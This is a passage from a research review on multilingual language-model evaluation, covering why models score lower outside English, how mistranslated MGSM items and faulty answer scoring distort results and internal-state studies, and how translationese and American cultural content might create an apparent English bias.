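The simplest explanation for the accuracy gap is that models have seen more reasoning in English. The original Qwen2.5 models answer in the language of the question, whereas s1, which differs only in its 1,000 extra training examples, reasons mostly in English. So little training seems unlikely to have rebuilt the internal computation around English, so the trace language looks more like a habit learned in training. Results from the R1-distilled models support this. DeepSeek trained them on English and Chinese traces, and when Qi and colleagues asked the 32-billion-parameter version, in Japanese, to think in Japanese about AIME problems, 80% of its traces were in Chinese, which would be strange if it simply thought in English. Such training may also make models worse in other languages. In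 the MGSM scores that *Crosslingual Reasoning through Test-Time Scaling* lists for models with 14 billion parameters, Qwen2.5 solves 50.8% of the Telugu problems and the R1-distilled version 22.4%. Some of the accuracy lost by forcing a Telugu trace could therefore come from this damage. In *GRPO Beyond English*, where models practised in the language being tested, the gap is smaller, as the training-data explanation predicts, although the benchmarks and models differ from those of Qi and colleagues.

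Alternatively, the model may compute equally well in both languages but word its steps better in English. Each written step becomes input for the next, so clumsy wording can cause errors later. Low-resource languages also tend to need more tokens for the same content, so a limit on trace length can cut them off sooner. Direct answers avoid both problems because the model writes only a numeral. Without steps, PaLM scored 22.0% in English and averaged 18.3% in the other languages, a gap of about four points. With steps in the question's language, the gap was nearly 16 points (62.4% against 46.7%). The wider gap suggests that writing adds to the difficulty, but the contrast is smaller in relative terms, since the other languages reached 83% of the English score without steps and 75% with them. The direct scores are also so low that they mainly reflect performance on the easiest problems.

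The third explanation is that the model misunderstands the question. This is clear in GPT-3's Telugu scores, which rose from 0.4% to 5.6% when the steps were switched to English, and to 42.8% when the question was translated. Pairing an English question with native-language steps is a more useful comparison, which Shi and colleagues did not run but Lim and colleagues did, on Qwen2.5. The 7-billion-parameter model's Swahili score rose from 16.0% to 63.1% when they translated only the question into English. The model still had to write its steps in Swahili, so most of its difficulty had been in reading. The scores leave out replies in the wrong language, so the two conditions may cover different problems, but that is unlikely to explain a 47-point gap. For the 72-billion-parameter model, translation helped in Swahili (68.0% to 85.5%) and hurt in Thai (90.8% to 86.3%), presumably because the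 model already read Thai well and the translations added errors.

Mitra and Agrawal (2026), in *Choosing the Right Language Mode at Inference Time for Multilingual Reliability*, found a similar reading problem without any written reasoning. On Belebele in Urdu and Yoruba, English translations raised the accuracy of the 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 from 46% to 85%, while Llama 3.1 8B stayed at 44%. Llama's result is odd because the translated questions should be nearly the same English text whichever language they came from. Qwen3 did about equally well on all the translations, but Llama scored 82% on those from high-resource languages. Something in the set-up may be responsible, so Llama's lack of improvement isn't good evidence that it understands Urdu and Yoruba as well as English. Mitra and Agrawal call their error categories "behavioral signatures", not causal diagnoses.

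### What accuracy can rule out

If translating the question restores a model's score, the model could already do the arithmetic, so a general lack of reasoning ability did not cause the lower score. The gain that Etxaniz and colleagues measured from self-translation also counts against a silent pivot to English that works as well as written translation. If LLaMA already translated every question internally as accurately as it does in writing, writing the translation out should have helped little. A less reliable pivot would still fit the result, since written text gives the model more to work from.

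The scores can also be evidence against completely separate pathways for each language. After English-only fine-tuning, the 14-billion-parameter s1 solved 57.2% of the Swahili problems, compared with 40.4% for the original Qwen2.5. It must therefore be able to use what it learned in English on problems it reads in Swahili. But s1 writes its steps in English, so the result isn't evidence about what happens when a model writes in Swahili.

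Comparing average accuracy does not distinguish the two English hypotheses from a neutral representation, and neither does the reasoning trace. Qi and colleagues did not test whether their models use the trace to reach the answer, and Liu and colleagues found that models can sometimes answer correctly before the trace contains the result.

Individual errors are more informative than averages, because a lexical pivot should cause some mistakes that only English wording can explain, such as answering 亮 ("bright") for 轻 ("not heavy") because both can be translated as "light". The Hindi trace for the pen-pal problem could serve as a test. If QwQ-32B had silently produced the same faulty English sentence, it should have lost "to each of them" in Hindi too, but it did not. One sampled answer proves very little, but running a set of problems with known English ambiguities many times each would test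 the prediction properly. The items would need careful checking first, since a mistranslated question can produce the same kind of error.

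## Checking translations and answer scoring

Mistranslated questions are fairly common even in MGSM, which professionals translated. Peter, Vilar and colleagues at Google (2025) re-examined the benchmark in *Mind the Gap... or Not?*, first testing eleven models on the original set. As usual, the models scored in the mid to high 90s in English and lower in every other language. GPT-5 solved 97.6% of the problems in English, 95.2% in Swahili and only 80.0% in French, although it had almost certainly seen far more French than Swahili. French was the worst language for five of the eleven models, which suggested a fault in the test. The researchers found that some translations had changed the problem and that the scoring program marked some correct answers wrong.

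### Repairing the questions

Reading 2,500 translations by hand is slow, so Peter and colleagues used the models' failures to find suspect items:

1. They put each translated question to several models and flagged it if most of the strong ones failed.
2. Gemini 2.5 Pro, a Google model, translated the flagged question again.
3. Gemini checked that the new translation kept every relevant fact.
4. They put the new version to the models. If it failed this test, they repeated the process or, where the English original was ambiguous, reworded that.

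The German errors were often a matter of one or two words:

| English original | German version, in English | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| Every second glass costs 60% of the price | Each additional glass costs 60% of the price | Too many glasses get the discount |
| How many girls are not in the girl scout? | How many girls are in the girl scout? | The question is about the other group |
| An orange costs 5 less than a watermelon | An orange costs 5 times less than a watermelon | Subtraction becomes division |
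| On Tuesday he walked 6 times as far as on Monday | On Thursday he walked 6 times as far as on Monday | Most models still gave the expected answer |

For 16 glasses at $5 each, the English wording gives 8 × 5 + 8 × 3 = 64 dollars, and the German wording gives 5 + 15 × 3 = 50 dollars. A model that reads the German correctly would answer 50 and be marked wrong.

The Thursday error shows that the method can miss mistakes. Most models guessed the intended day from context, so the loop never flagged the item, and the researchers noticed the error only when they read the question themselves. Other errors of this kind may well remain.

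They also changed 22 of the English questions. One wrongly described Adrien's salary of $40,000 as 30% higher than Lylah's, when the expected answer requires hers to be 30% lower than his. Others had more than one defensible answer. In one, Gene is 34, has taken four holidays a year since he was 23, and sews a quilt block for each holiday. The quilt has 44 or 48 blocks, depending on whether the first and last years both count.

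*What Makes Good Multilingual Reasoning?* (Ki, Duh and Carpuat, 2026) reports that the corrected set, MGSM-Rev2, changes 15.8% of the questions on average, or about 40 per language. Most of the changes only made a question clearer, so the rate of mistranslation is lower.

### Correct answers marked wrong

Peter and colleagues began with a widely used scoring program from the website Kaggle. It takes the last number after the word "Answer" (or its equivalent in the language of the question), deletes commas, treats a full stop as a decimal point and drops any zeros after it. This suits English but not French or German, where a comma often marks decimals and a full stop or a space can separate thousands. Their replacement takes the last number in the response, drops a final ",00" or ".00" and deletes all other separators. Tracing a few French answers through the two programs gives:

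| Model writes | Meaning | Kaggle program | Replacement |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.000 | Two thousand | 2 | 2000 |
| 2 000 | Two thousand | 000 | 2000 |
| 15,00 | Fifteen | 1500 | 15 |
| 12,5 | Twelve and a half | 125 | 125 |

The replacement still gets the case in the last row wrong. This matters little on MGSM, whose answers are whole numbers, but Peter and colleagues warn against using the program on other tasks without revising it.

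Models often answered Bengali questions in Bengali digits, which never match an answer key in Arabic numerals. The replacement converts each digit to its Arabic counterpart.

Peter and colleagues report the effect of each repair separately. These four cases (per cent correct) show how much it varies:

| Model and language | Original test | New scoring only | New questions only | Both | English, before → after both |
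|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5, French | 80.0 | 90.0 | 88.0 | 98.4 | 97.6 → 99.6 |
| Gemma 3 27B, Bengali | 45.2 | 86.4 | 44.0 | 91.2 | 98.4 → 100.0 |
| Gemma 3 12B, German | 87.2 | 87.2 | 93.6 | 93.6 | 94.4 → 97.2 |
| GPT-OSS 20B, Swahili | 75.6 | 76.8 | 79.6 | 81.2 | 97.6 → 99.6 |

GPT-5's gap between English and French fell from 17.6 points to 1.2, a difference of three problems out of 250. Better scoring accounted for slightly more than half of the French improvement. For Gemma in Bengali, almost all of the improvement came from using a scoring program that could read Bengali digits. With the old program, correcting the translated questions slightly lowered Gemma's score, so someone who fixed only the translations would have concluded that the corrections made no difference.

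An average over languages can hide a failure like this. UK Government BEIS's *MGSM*, a published implementation of the benchmark, averages exact-match scores over all eleven languages. Gemma's 41 lost points in Bengali would lower such an average by less than four. A low score is also easy to misread when it is visible. On an archived MGSM leaderboard where Bengali came last, Vals AI suggests imbalanced training data as the likely cause. That may be true, but we can't tell from the scores without checking which digits the models wrote.

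### What remains after the repairs

The gap between languages nearly disappears for the strongest models. The difference between the best and worst language is 1.2 points for Gemini 2.5 Pro, 1.6 for GPT-5 and 2.0 for Claude Sonnet 4.5, and English is not the top language for any of them.

Even after the repairs, weaker models do worse in some languages than in English. GPT-OSS 20B, a small open model from OpenAI, scores 18.4 points lower in Swahili than in English, compared with 22.0 points lower before. Anyone studying the hidden states of such a model should expect real differences between languages even on a corrected test.

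Repairing the Swahili items raised scores by 3 to 7 points, depending on the model. Faulty items can hardly explain the 47-point gain that Lim and colleagues observed when they gave a small Qwen2.5 model English questions instead of Swahili ones, but they could explain an English advantage of a few points. Comparing English and German reasoning steps on the same German question is safer, because any mistranslation affects both conditions.

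Gemini translated and verified the new questions in MGSM-Rev2, which might favour Gemini, although Peter and colleagues consider the effect negligible because all the strong models now solve nearly every question. A bigger concern is that the translation loop keeps a version only once models can solve it, which partly guarantees near-perfect scores. If a Telugu question was correct but hard for models to read, the loop would have replaced it with an easier wording and removed a real difficulty along with the errors. Many of the corrected errors are obvious to any German speaker, so such replacements are unlikely to be the main reason for the improvement, but only a bilingual reader could tell how often they happened.

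A saturated test also cannot show that harder problems have no gap. The English advantage on competition mathematics and graduate-level science in the previous section may be real, but many of those questions were machine-translated, so they need the same checks.

### How much translation errors explain elsewhere

Thellmann, Stadler and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying the Impact of Translation Errors on Multilingual LLM Evaluation*, estimated the cost of translation errors without repairing anything. They took questions from three English benchmarks, including GSM8K, that the commercial system DeepL had translated into 20 European languages. Several language models marked the translation errors in a sample of 651 translated items. The researchers then compared these marks with the answers of eight other models, fitting

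$$\Pr(y=1) = \sigma\left(\beta_T T + \beta_S S + \beta_{EN}\, y^{EN} + C\right)$$

Here $y$ is 1 if a model answers the translated item correctly, and $y^{EN}$ is 1 if the same model answers the English original correctly. $T$ indicates at least one translation error, and $S$ indicates a flaw in the English source. $C$ adjusts for language, benchmark and model, and $\sigma$ turns the sum into a probability.

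An item with a translation error was about 6 to 8 percentage points less likely to be answered correctly, depending on which model had marked the errors. Among items that the tested model solved in English, the drop was 6 to 11 points. Flaws in the English source had a smaller and less certain effect.

The eight models solved 73.0% of the items in English and 58.9% in translation, a gap of 14.1 points. GPT-5.2 marked translation errors in 63% of the translated observations, with an average drop of 6.76 points. This gives an overall loss of about 4.3 points, so translation errors would account for about 30% of the gap. The estimate is rough because the study is correlational, and sentences that are hard to translate may also be hard for models to read, even when the translation is right. For the strongest models on MGSM, by contrast, faulty questions and scoring explained nearly all of the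 gap.

Correcting for the errors hardly changed the ranking of the eight models, since their scores all dropped by similar amounts. The stable ranking is reassuring for anyone choosing a model, but it doesn't help researchers comparing languages within one model.

Rajaee, Choenni and colleagues (2025) are more optimistic in *An Empirical Analysis of Machine Translation for Expanding Multilingual Benchmarks*, from the machine-translation conference WMT. They took four tasks, including XCOPA, that already had professional translations and translated the English test sets again with NLLB, an open translation model. They compared three model families' accuracy on the human and machine translations. The average difference was about 2.6 points according to their results section, but under 1.5 according to their introduction.

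Some individual results changed by more than the average, in both directions. When the model AYA-101 chose the right ending for a story, machine translation lowered its accuracy from 94% to 86% in Burmese and from 90% to 82% in Russian. On XCOPA in Quechua, machine translation raised the accuracy of XLM-R, an older model, from 49% to 59%. All four tasks are classification tasks with two or three options, so a model can often choose correctly even if a sentence is slightly wrong. None of them involves mathematics. Translation errors are more likely to matter in an arithmetic problem, because one wrong number or a missing "not" usually changes the answer.

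Rajaee and colleagues also asked a language model to find serious translation errors and removed the items with more than two. By their own results, this narrowed the gap between human and machine versions in 12 of 35 combinations of task and language, widened it in 4 and left it unchanged in 19, although they report that it narrowed the gap in most cases. Automatic filtering of this kind is a weak substitute for a correct translation.

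Even on MGSM-Rev2, Ki and colleagues found that four small reasoning models were still more likely to answer a question correctly if it had a higher automatic translation-quality score. They also searched the models' written reasoning for patterns that predict success. In Bengali, accuracy was 28 points lower when the model discussed possible translation errors in the question. Some of those questions may contain real errors, but a model that reads Bengali badly might also report errors in a correct translation.

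### How faulty items distort a study of hidden states

A faulty item lowers a leaderboard score by a fraction of a point. It can do more damage in a study of model internals, because researchers often select items by whether the model answered them correctly, which concentrates the faulty items in one group.

In the girl scouts question, for example, a class might have 30 girls, 12 of them scouts. The English version asks how many are not scouts (18), and the German version asks how many are (12). A model that answers 18 in English and 12 in German is right both times, but its German answer is scored as wrong because the answer key lists 18. The item then looks ideal for activation patching, since the model seems to succeed in English and fail in German. Suppose a researcher copies a hidden state from the English run into the German run and the output changes to 18. The patch has replaced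 the correct answer to the German question with the correct answer to the English one, but the researcher could wrongly conclude that the English state supplied reasoning that was missing in German.

Such items can account for a large share of the apparent failures. Gemma 3 12B failed 32 German problems on the original MGSM and 16 on the corrected set. The new scoring made no difference, so the drop came from the changes to the questions.

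Other methods have similar problems. If a researcher compares the similarity of English and German hidden states on solved and failed items, the failed group will contain more pairs whose two versions are different problems. Their states should differ more for that reason alone, which could look like evidence that a model reasons well only when its German states are close to its English ones. A researcher using the logit lens may look for 18 in the middle layers of the German run, not find it, and conclude that the answer forms late or not at all.

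Scoring errors can put correct runs in the incorrect group. The original scoring marked 137 of Gemma 3 27B's Bengali answers wrong, but about 103 of those were right. A comparison of "correct" and "incorrect" Bengali runs would therefore mostly have compared correct runs with other correct runs. The runs marked correct would also have been unrepresentative, because they were mainly those in which Gemma wrote Arabic numerals. If writing Arabic numerals is associated with more English-like processing, selecting those runs would overstate how much Gemma reasons in latent English.

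A translation error can matter even when it leaves the answer unchanged. If the English version has "Tuesday" where the German has "Donnerstag" (Thursday), the hidden states at those words should differ whatever language the model works in. A researcher comparing the two versions word by word would then mistake a difference in meaning for a difference in language.

Researchers could keep the old, mistranslated German items as a test for leakage, as long as the context does not reveal the intended meaning. For example, the German wording of the glasses problem gives 50, so a model that answers 64 may be recalling the English original from its training data.

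### Checks before probing

Most of these checks are cheap compared with the experiments that follow.

1. Use MGSM-Rev2 for all eleven languages, including English. Combining its German questions with the original English ones would create new mismatches. AfriMGSM, BenchMAX and the lowest level of PolyMath reuse MGSM's problems and may have inherited the faulty English wording, so check their versions of the 22 changed questions.
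2. Compare the numbers, units and dates in each pair of versions automatically. Thellmann and colleagues found a Danish GSM8K item in which 2 miles had become 3 km, and a short script would catch that. It would not catch a missing "not".
3. Have a bilingual reader check every item that enters the final analysis, with particular attention to negation, rounding, comparisons such as "5 less" and "5 times less", and what the question asks for. A patching study may use only a few dozen items, so this takes hours rather than weeks. A language model can help but should not replace the reader: GPT-5.2, the best automatic annotator that Thellmann and colleagues tested, marked only 44% of the passages that professional translators had marked as errors. The reader can also note translations that are correct but still sound translated, which is a separate problem.
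4. Give each translated item several times to strong models other than the one under study. If they agree on the same "wrong" answer, the question or the key is probably at fault. If they all give the expected answer, the item may still contain a harmless-looking error like the one about Thursday.
5. Test the scoring program on known correct answers in every local format, including 2.000, 2 000, 15,00 and native digits. Then read the outputs that it marks wrong, or at least a sample from each language. In a logit-lens study, look for the answer in native digits as well as Arabic ones.
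6. If an item is faulty in one language and cannot be repaired, remove it from all of them, so that the remaining sets still contain the same problems. Then recount the solved and failed items before choosing any for patching.

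## English wording and cultural content left in translated problems

A correct translation can still be one that no native speaker would have written. It may follow English word order and describe people paying for baseball tickets in dollars. This needn't lower a model's score much, but if a researcher finds traces of English in the model's hidden states, some of them may have come from the question.

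### Translationese

*Translationese* means the systematic features that distinguish translated text from text originally written in the same language. Some come from the source language, because translators tend to keep its word order and translate its phrases literally. For example, "$4 each" easily becomes "4 Dollar jedes" in German, although "je 4 Dollar" is more usual. Other features, such as simpler vocabulary and spelling out what the original left implicit, seem to appear regardless of the source language.

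A translated sentence often sounds fine on its own, because many of the differences between translated and native text are in how often certain features appear. In *An Investigation of Translationese in the Generations of Multilingual Large Language Models*, Valentini, Wright and colleagues (2026) trained classifiers on features such as sentence length, sequences of word classes and the frequency of function words. The strongest feature in German was "auch" (also), which native writers use more often than translators do. The classifiers sorted passages of about 2,000 tokens from the European Parliament's proceedings into native and translated with over 99% accuracy in German, Spanish and Greek. On a stricter selection of texts by confirmed native speakers, accuracy was 97% in German and 89% in Spanish.

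A single grade-school problem is far too short for this method. A researcher could still retrain the classifier on similar texts, then pool all 250 MGSM problems in a language to measure how translated they sound.

### Effects on accuracy

Artetxe, Labaka and Agirre (2020), in *Translation Artifacts in Cross-lingual Transfer Learning*, showed early on that the translation process itself affects how models behave. They studied natural language inference, in which a model decides whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. In XNLI, the standard translated set for this task, professionals translated the two sentences of each item separately. If the English sentences share a word, it may be translated differently in each, which removes an overlap that models rely on.

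The researchers trained XLM-R, a multilingual model, on either original English examples or machine translations of them. Training on the translations raised its accuracy on XNLI's translated Spanish items by 1.0 to 2.0 points. On 2,490 new items that native speakers wrote in Spanish, it changed accuracy by only −0.2 to +0.4 points. Even machine-translated Finnish training data helped with the translated Spanish items. So the model benefited from training on translated text, largely regardless of that text's language.

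Artetxe and colleagues distinguish this effect from translationese proper because it comes from translating related sentences without their context. It is less likely in MGSM if each translator sees the whole problem. Current models don't need task-specific training of this kind, so the effect may not be the same size for them.

A newer comparison uses 25 recent models. *Lost in Translation, Not in Confidence* (2026) gave them identical items in English, in the benchmark's own human translation and in a translation by a language model (per cent correct):

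| | English | Language-model translation | Human translation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Belebele | 98.8 | 97.7 | 94.1 |
| XNLI | 91.2 | 87.1 | 81.2 |

The models scored higher on the language-model translation than on the human one in all 23 combinations of benchmark and language, although only 12 of the differences were significant on their own. The suggested explanation is that language-model translations stay closer to the English. Mistakes by the human translators could also explain part of the difference. The gap between English and the other languages on Belebele shrinks from 4.7 points to 1.1 when a language model does the translating. The subsets of MCLM that GPT-4o translated could therefore make a model look more language-neutral than it is.

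English wording and translation errors can also mask each other. Lin, Liu and Li (2026), in *The Translation Tax Is Not a Scalar*, separate the two effects:

$$\text{score}_{\text{translated}} - \text{score}_{\text{natural}} = TT + E$$

The natural score is the score a model would get if the same items were worded naturally in the target language. $TT$, the "translation tax", is the gain from leftover English cues, and $E$ is the effect of errors in meaning, which usually lower the score. If the cues add three points and the errors subtract three, the translation seems to have had no effect.

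Nobody can observe the natural score, so Lin and colleagues estimated the tax indirectly for Chinese. Most of their estimates were between 1 and 5 points, and many were compatible with zero. In their most useful test, a language model rewrote translated items in more natural Chinese, keeping the same content, options and answer. This changed scores by about 10 points on items they had selected in advance as heavily marked by translation, and by 1.5 points on items with few such marks. Both figures exclude one model whose answers the scoring program often couldn't read. Wording alone can apparently matter a lot on some items and hardly at all on others, so a benchmark average is a poor guide to the effect on any one item.

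### How the question could supply the English signal

Translated wording could make a model with no English bias appear to have one, which is a bigger concern for someone studying the model's internals than any effect on accuracy. This could happen in at least three ways.

A translated problem can keep words that are also used in English. A German problem about Ashley, who buys baseball tickets in dollars, contains "Ashley", "Baseball", "Tickets" and "Dollar". If the logit lens shows "Dollar" in the middle layers, the model may be about to repeat a word from the question rather than reasoning in English.

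Word order could have a similar effect. In a literal German translation, the next word usually corresponds to the next word of the English sentence. A model that has seen many English texts alongside their translations may give that English word a high score at the same position. In natural German, the verb often comes at the end, so the word order would match the English less closely.

The third way affects any study that compares hidden states across languages. Suppose that a model is perfectly language-neutral and that its states reflect only the content and tone of a text. Let $x$ be the state for an English original. Each translator departs from the original a little, so the German version has the state $x + d_{de}$ and the Swahili version $x + d_{sw}$. If the two departures are unrelated (at right angles), the squared distances are

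$$\text{German to English: } \lVert d_{de} \rVert^2 \qquad \text{German to Swahili: } \lVert d_{de} \rVert^2 + \lVert d_{sw} \rVert^2$$

The German state is closer to the English state than to the Swahili one. If the German and Swahili states depart from the English one by the same amount, the squared distance from German to Swahili is twice that from German to English. English appears to be the centre of the space only because the problems were translated from English. If they had all been translated from Spanish, Spanish would appear to be the centre. English is the source language in MGSM and most of its successors, so the finding that other languages' states cluster around English can't by itself show whether the concept space is English-biased or language-neutral.

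English-like patterns can also come from the model's training text. If a model learned much of its German from translations, these patterns are part of the German it knows. *An Investigation of Translationese* found signs of this in model output. Its classifier labelled 60% of the German passages by Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash as translated, compared with 38% of those by Llama 3.3 70B. Valentini and colleagues consider two explanations, that the models work in English internally or that they imitate translated training data. Passages in Greek and Pashto looked less translated than those in German and Spanish. This is hard to explain if the models simply work through English, because we would then expect the weaker languages to look the most translated. It is consistent with the models having seen fewer translations into Greek and Pashto.

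*What Kind of Language Is Hard to Language-Model?* (2019) faced the same problem when comparing how well small models predict native and translated text. Most of the models' training data was translated, which could make translated text look easier to predict. The study therefore trained new models on equal amounts of native and translated text. Such retraining is feasible for a small model but not for Llama, so researchers studying an existing model can control the questions but not the training.

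### What existing studies say about hidden states

No published study appears to compare a model's hidden states on matched translated and natively written items. The closest evidence comes from Bayazit and colleagues, who applied their probes to INCLUDE, a collection of exam questions in 44 languages that were not translated from English. They read the hidden states in the middle of each question and classified the language of short continuations that the models produced from intermediate layers. The raw logit lens still put considerable weight on English, for instance in Llama 3.1, so translated wording can't be the only source of the English that the lens shows. How much it adds is unknown because INCLUDE has no translated counterpart.

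The risk of leftover English wording varies across studies of latent English. Wendler and colleagues translated their gap-filling sentences from English. Schut and colleagues used different sentences in each language for the same target word. For "animal", the English prompt is "They adopted a" and the Dutch one means "At the zoo I saw a special". These sentences aren't translations of each other, but they can still follow English wording. Their German prompt "Sie liebt es Zeit mit ihrem" closely follows "She loves spending time with her", where many German speakers would say "Sie verbringt gern Zeit mit ihrem".

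### Controls for the wording

The most direct control is to have native speakers reword the translated items. For their prompts, Valentini and colleagues asked German and Spanish speakers to memorise a task and then describe it in their own words, so that the original phrasing had less influence. Native speakers could do the same with maths problems, keeping the numbers and names, while a bilingual reader checks that the solution hasn't changed. Any rewording changes the tokens, so the study also needs a second ordinary translation of each item. If the English signal falls after the native rewording but not after the second translation, the English phrasing was probably responsible.

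Another control uses items first written in a language other than English. Artetxe and colleagues collected inference items in Spanish and had professionals translate them into English, the reverse of MGSM's direction. If these Spanish originals and Spanish items translated from English produce the same amount of English in the hidden states, English phrasing is an unlikely cause. For German, a researcher could translate the Spanish originals directly, provided that neither the translators nor their software go through English.

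Natively written items avoid translation but are hard to match with translated ones. Lin and colleagues compared six models' scores on INCLUDE's Chinese questions with their scores on a translated Chinese version of MMLU, a large English examination set. DeepSeek's model scored 84.5% on the native questions and 76.7% on the translated ones, while GPT-4o scored 78% on both. DeepSeek's model may handle natural Chinese better, or it may know more about what Chinese schools teach. Comparing hidden states on the two sets of questions would leave the same ambiguity.

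| Comparison | If the wording supplies the English signal | If the model supplies it |
|---|---|---|
| Literal translation and native rewording of the same item | The signal falls after rewording | It stays about the same |
| German items translated from English and from Spanish | Less English in the items from Spanish | The same amount in both |
| Translated items and native items of similar difficulty | Little English on native items | Similar amounts on both |

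A mixed result is quite possible, so researchers should report the size of the change as well as whether it is significant. Paired versions help in estimating that size. If the change in English probability varied between items with a standard deviation of 0.2, 100 pairs would give a standard error of 0.02 for the mean change.

### Cultural content

Translated problems keep their original cultural content even when the wording is native. *Mathematics Isn't Culture-Free* (2025) points out that nearly all of GSM8K's problems are set in the United States, with American names, dollars and activities such as going to baseball games. MGSM inherits these settings, including the girl scouts in the question that its German translator got wrong.

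The largest study of such content examined MMLU, which covers 57 subjects from algebra to law. For *Global MMLU*, Singh, Romanou and colleagues (2024) had 200 annotators review 2,850 of its questions and mark those that require knowledge of a particular culture, region or dialect. They marked 28% overall, but 68% in the humanities and about 3% in science, technology and mathematics. Of the questions that depend on geographical knowledge, 84.9% concern North America or Europe.

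Singh and colleagues then ranked 14 models in each language. Rankings based only on the culturally sensitive questions differed from those based on all the annotated questions by an average of 5.7 rank changes, compared with 3.4 for rankings based on the remaining questions. This gap probably overstates the effect of culture. The remaining questions make up 72% of the annotated set, so rankings based on them were bound to resemble the overall ones. Also, more than half of the sensitive questions are from the humanities, and some models may be better at those subjects.

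A problem can have cultural content without requiring cultural knowledge. Subtracting 12 dollars from 20 requires no knowledge of America, so GSM8K would look almost free of culture if we counted only problems that require such knowledge. Karim, Karim and colleagues (2025), in *Lost in Cultural Translation*, found names, foods, places or other replaceable items in 1,198 of the 1,319 GSM8K test problems, or 91%. They replaced these with equivalents from Haiti, Moldova, Pakistan, the Solomon Islands, Somalia and Suriname. They kept all the problems in English and left the numbers unchanged, so only the cultural content differed.

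Fourteen models generally did worse on the new versions. Llama 3.1 8B had the largest drop, 5.9 percentage points, while Claude 3.5 Sonnet lost as little as 0.3. A problem counted as solved only if the model got it right all three times, which magnifies small differences. If the attempts were independent, a fall from 97% to 95% per attempt would show up as a fall from 91.3% to 85.7%, or 5.5 points. Repeated attempts at the same problem tend to succeed or fail together, so the real magnification is smaller.

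Some replacements also changed more than the setting. In one problem, Lisa and Peter sell 64 chocolate bars. In the Pakistani version, Momna Janjua and Yusra Shah sell 64 "Sai bhaji", a spinach and lentil dish that is not sold by the piece. Another replacement changed "wife" to "jija", which means a sister's husband. Implausible stories, as well as unfamiliar ones, may have caused some of the models' errors. Still, the study shows that details irrelevant to the arithmetic can affect the result.

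American content in translated problems could confound research on model internals. A model's training text about baseball is probably mostly in English, so a Swahili question about baseball may evoke English-like states even if the model handles questions about Kenyan markets in some other way. Nobody seems to have tested this. The swapped problems that Karim and colleagues made can't settle it because their prompts are in English, but translated versions could.

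### Localised and natively written problems

Localising a problem means replacing its foreign details with local ones. *Who Brought Easter Eggs to Eid?* (2026), which audits how three language models adapt 60 GSM8K problems into seven languages, also requires the mathematical structure and difficulty to stay the same. This can be difficult when currencies change. A $4 ticket can become a 4-euro ticket, but a 4-yen ticket would be absurdly cheap, and a realistic price in yen would change the calculation. Karim and colleagues found that models treated 0.1 Haitian gourdes as 1 gourde although they handled 0.1 dollars correctly, perhaps because people rarely use such small amounts of gourdes. *Bridging the Culture Gap* (2025), which swaps only names, organisations and currencies, left a considerable share of its problems unchanged because they contained none of these.

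Some benchmarks use problems written in the target language from the start. For *MultiNRC* (Fabbri, Mares and colleagues, 2025), native speakers wrote 1,055 reasoning questions in French, Spanish and Chinese. About half involve grammar, puns or riddles that have no English equivalent. The rest, which annotators also translated into English, involve local customs or calculations with a cultural element, such as old Spanish units of measurement. In mid-2025 the best of 14 models, OpenAI's o3-pro, solved 49% of all the questions.

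On the mathematical questions, the English versions raised average accuracy by 19.1 points for Spanish and 12.5 for Chinese, but only 1.0 for French. On the cultural questions, the changes were small, at −5.0 points for French, +3.5 for Spanish and +1.4 for Chinese. Fabbri and colleagues suggest that models retrieve the facts needed for the calculations more easily in English. Like the gains from self-translation that Etxaniz and colleagues measured, this would be some evidence that models' silent pivot through English, if they make one, is less effective than a written translation.

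However, the comparison is complicated by how they selected questions. They kept only those that at least three of five leading models had failed in the original language. Some of those failures were presumably bad luck, and the English versions were not filtered this way, so English scores would tend to be higher even if language made no difference. The filter can't explain all of the gains, since the French questions were filtered too and scores on their English versions were barely higher.

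The puns could make a good test of a lexical English pivot. One French question depends on "marre tôt" (fed up early) sounding like "marteau" (hammer). The pun disappears in English translation, so a model that solves it must have kept some information about the French words. Fabbri and colleagues report that o3 found this pun and Gemini 2.5 Pro missed it. Both models can write out reasoning before they answer, so o3's success is only weak evidence about hidden computation. Testing an open model that answers without writing out its reasoning would be more informative, but the set is probably too hard for small models, since Llama 4 Maverick solved only 8% of it.

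### One problem in four versions

Here is an invented example of an original English problem: "Ashley has $20. She buys 3 tickets for a baseball game for $4 each. How many dollars does she have left?"

| Version | German | In English | What changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Literal | Ashley hat 20 Dollar. Sie kauft 3 Tickets für ein Baseballspiel für 4 Dollar jedes. Wie viele Dollar hat sie übrig? | As the original | Only the language |
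| Reworded | Von ihren 20 Dollar kauft Ashley 3 Karten für ein Baseballspiel, das Stück zu 4 Dollar. Wie viel Geld bleibt ihr? | Out of her 20 dollars, Ashley buys 3 tickets for a baseball game, at 4 dollars apiece. How much money does she have left? | Phrasing |
| Localised | Lena hat 20 Euro. Sie kauft 3 Tickets für ein Fußballspiel für 4 Euro jedes. Wie viele Euro hat sie übrig? | Lena has 20 euros. She buys 3 tickets for a football match for 4 euros each. How many euros does she have left? | Setting |
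| Native | Lena geht mit zwei Freundinnen zum Fußball. Der Eintritt kostet 4 Euro, und sie zahlt für alle mit einem Zwanziger. Wie viel bekommt sie zurück? | Lena goes to the football with two friends. Entry costs 4 euros, and she pays for everyone with a twenty. How much does she get back? | Phrasing, setting and steps |

In the first three versions, the solution is 3 × 4 = 12, then 20 − 12 = 8. The native version has the same answer, but the model must first add Lena to her two friends and recognise "Zwanziger" as a 20-euro note. If the model fails on this version, the cause may be the German or the extra step. Patching is also harder to interpret, because a researcher could copy the hidden state of the "3" in the literal version, but the native version has no "3" in its text.

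The reworded and localised versions are more useful for most studies of model internals because each differs from the literal version in only one way. Comparing each with the literal version therefore isolates the effect of phrasing in the first case and setting in the second. If the amount of English in the hidden states drops only with the localised version, the researcher can attribute the drop to cultural details such as dollars and baseball.

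Localising problems separately for each language makes the versions less parallel, because the German problem is then about football and euros while the Swahili one is about something else. An easy solution is to use details that are familiar everywhere, such as apples in boxes, in every version, including the English one. Selecting suitable items from MGSM won't yield enough problems. In GSM8K's test set, 121 of 1,319 problems had nothing cultural to replace, and the same proportion of MGSM's 250 would be about 23.

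Translated items may still be adequate for comparing models' scores. *Gold vs. Translation* (2026) uses 29 models to compare translated MMLU with native tests in five Nordic and Baltic languages. It concludes that translations are a reasonable substitute where the content is part of a widely shared curriculum. School arithmetic presumably qualifies. There is no comparable result for hidden states, so a claim of latent English based on translated problems needs to be checked on at least a subset of those problems after rewording. Natively written problems are best kept for a final check that the pattern also appears outside translated text.

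## Allowing for unequal difficulty across languages

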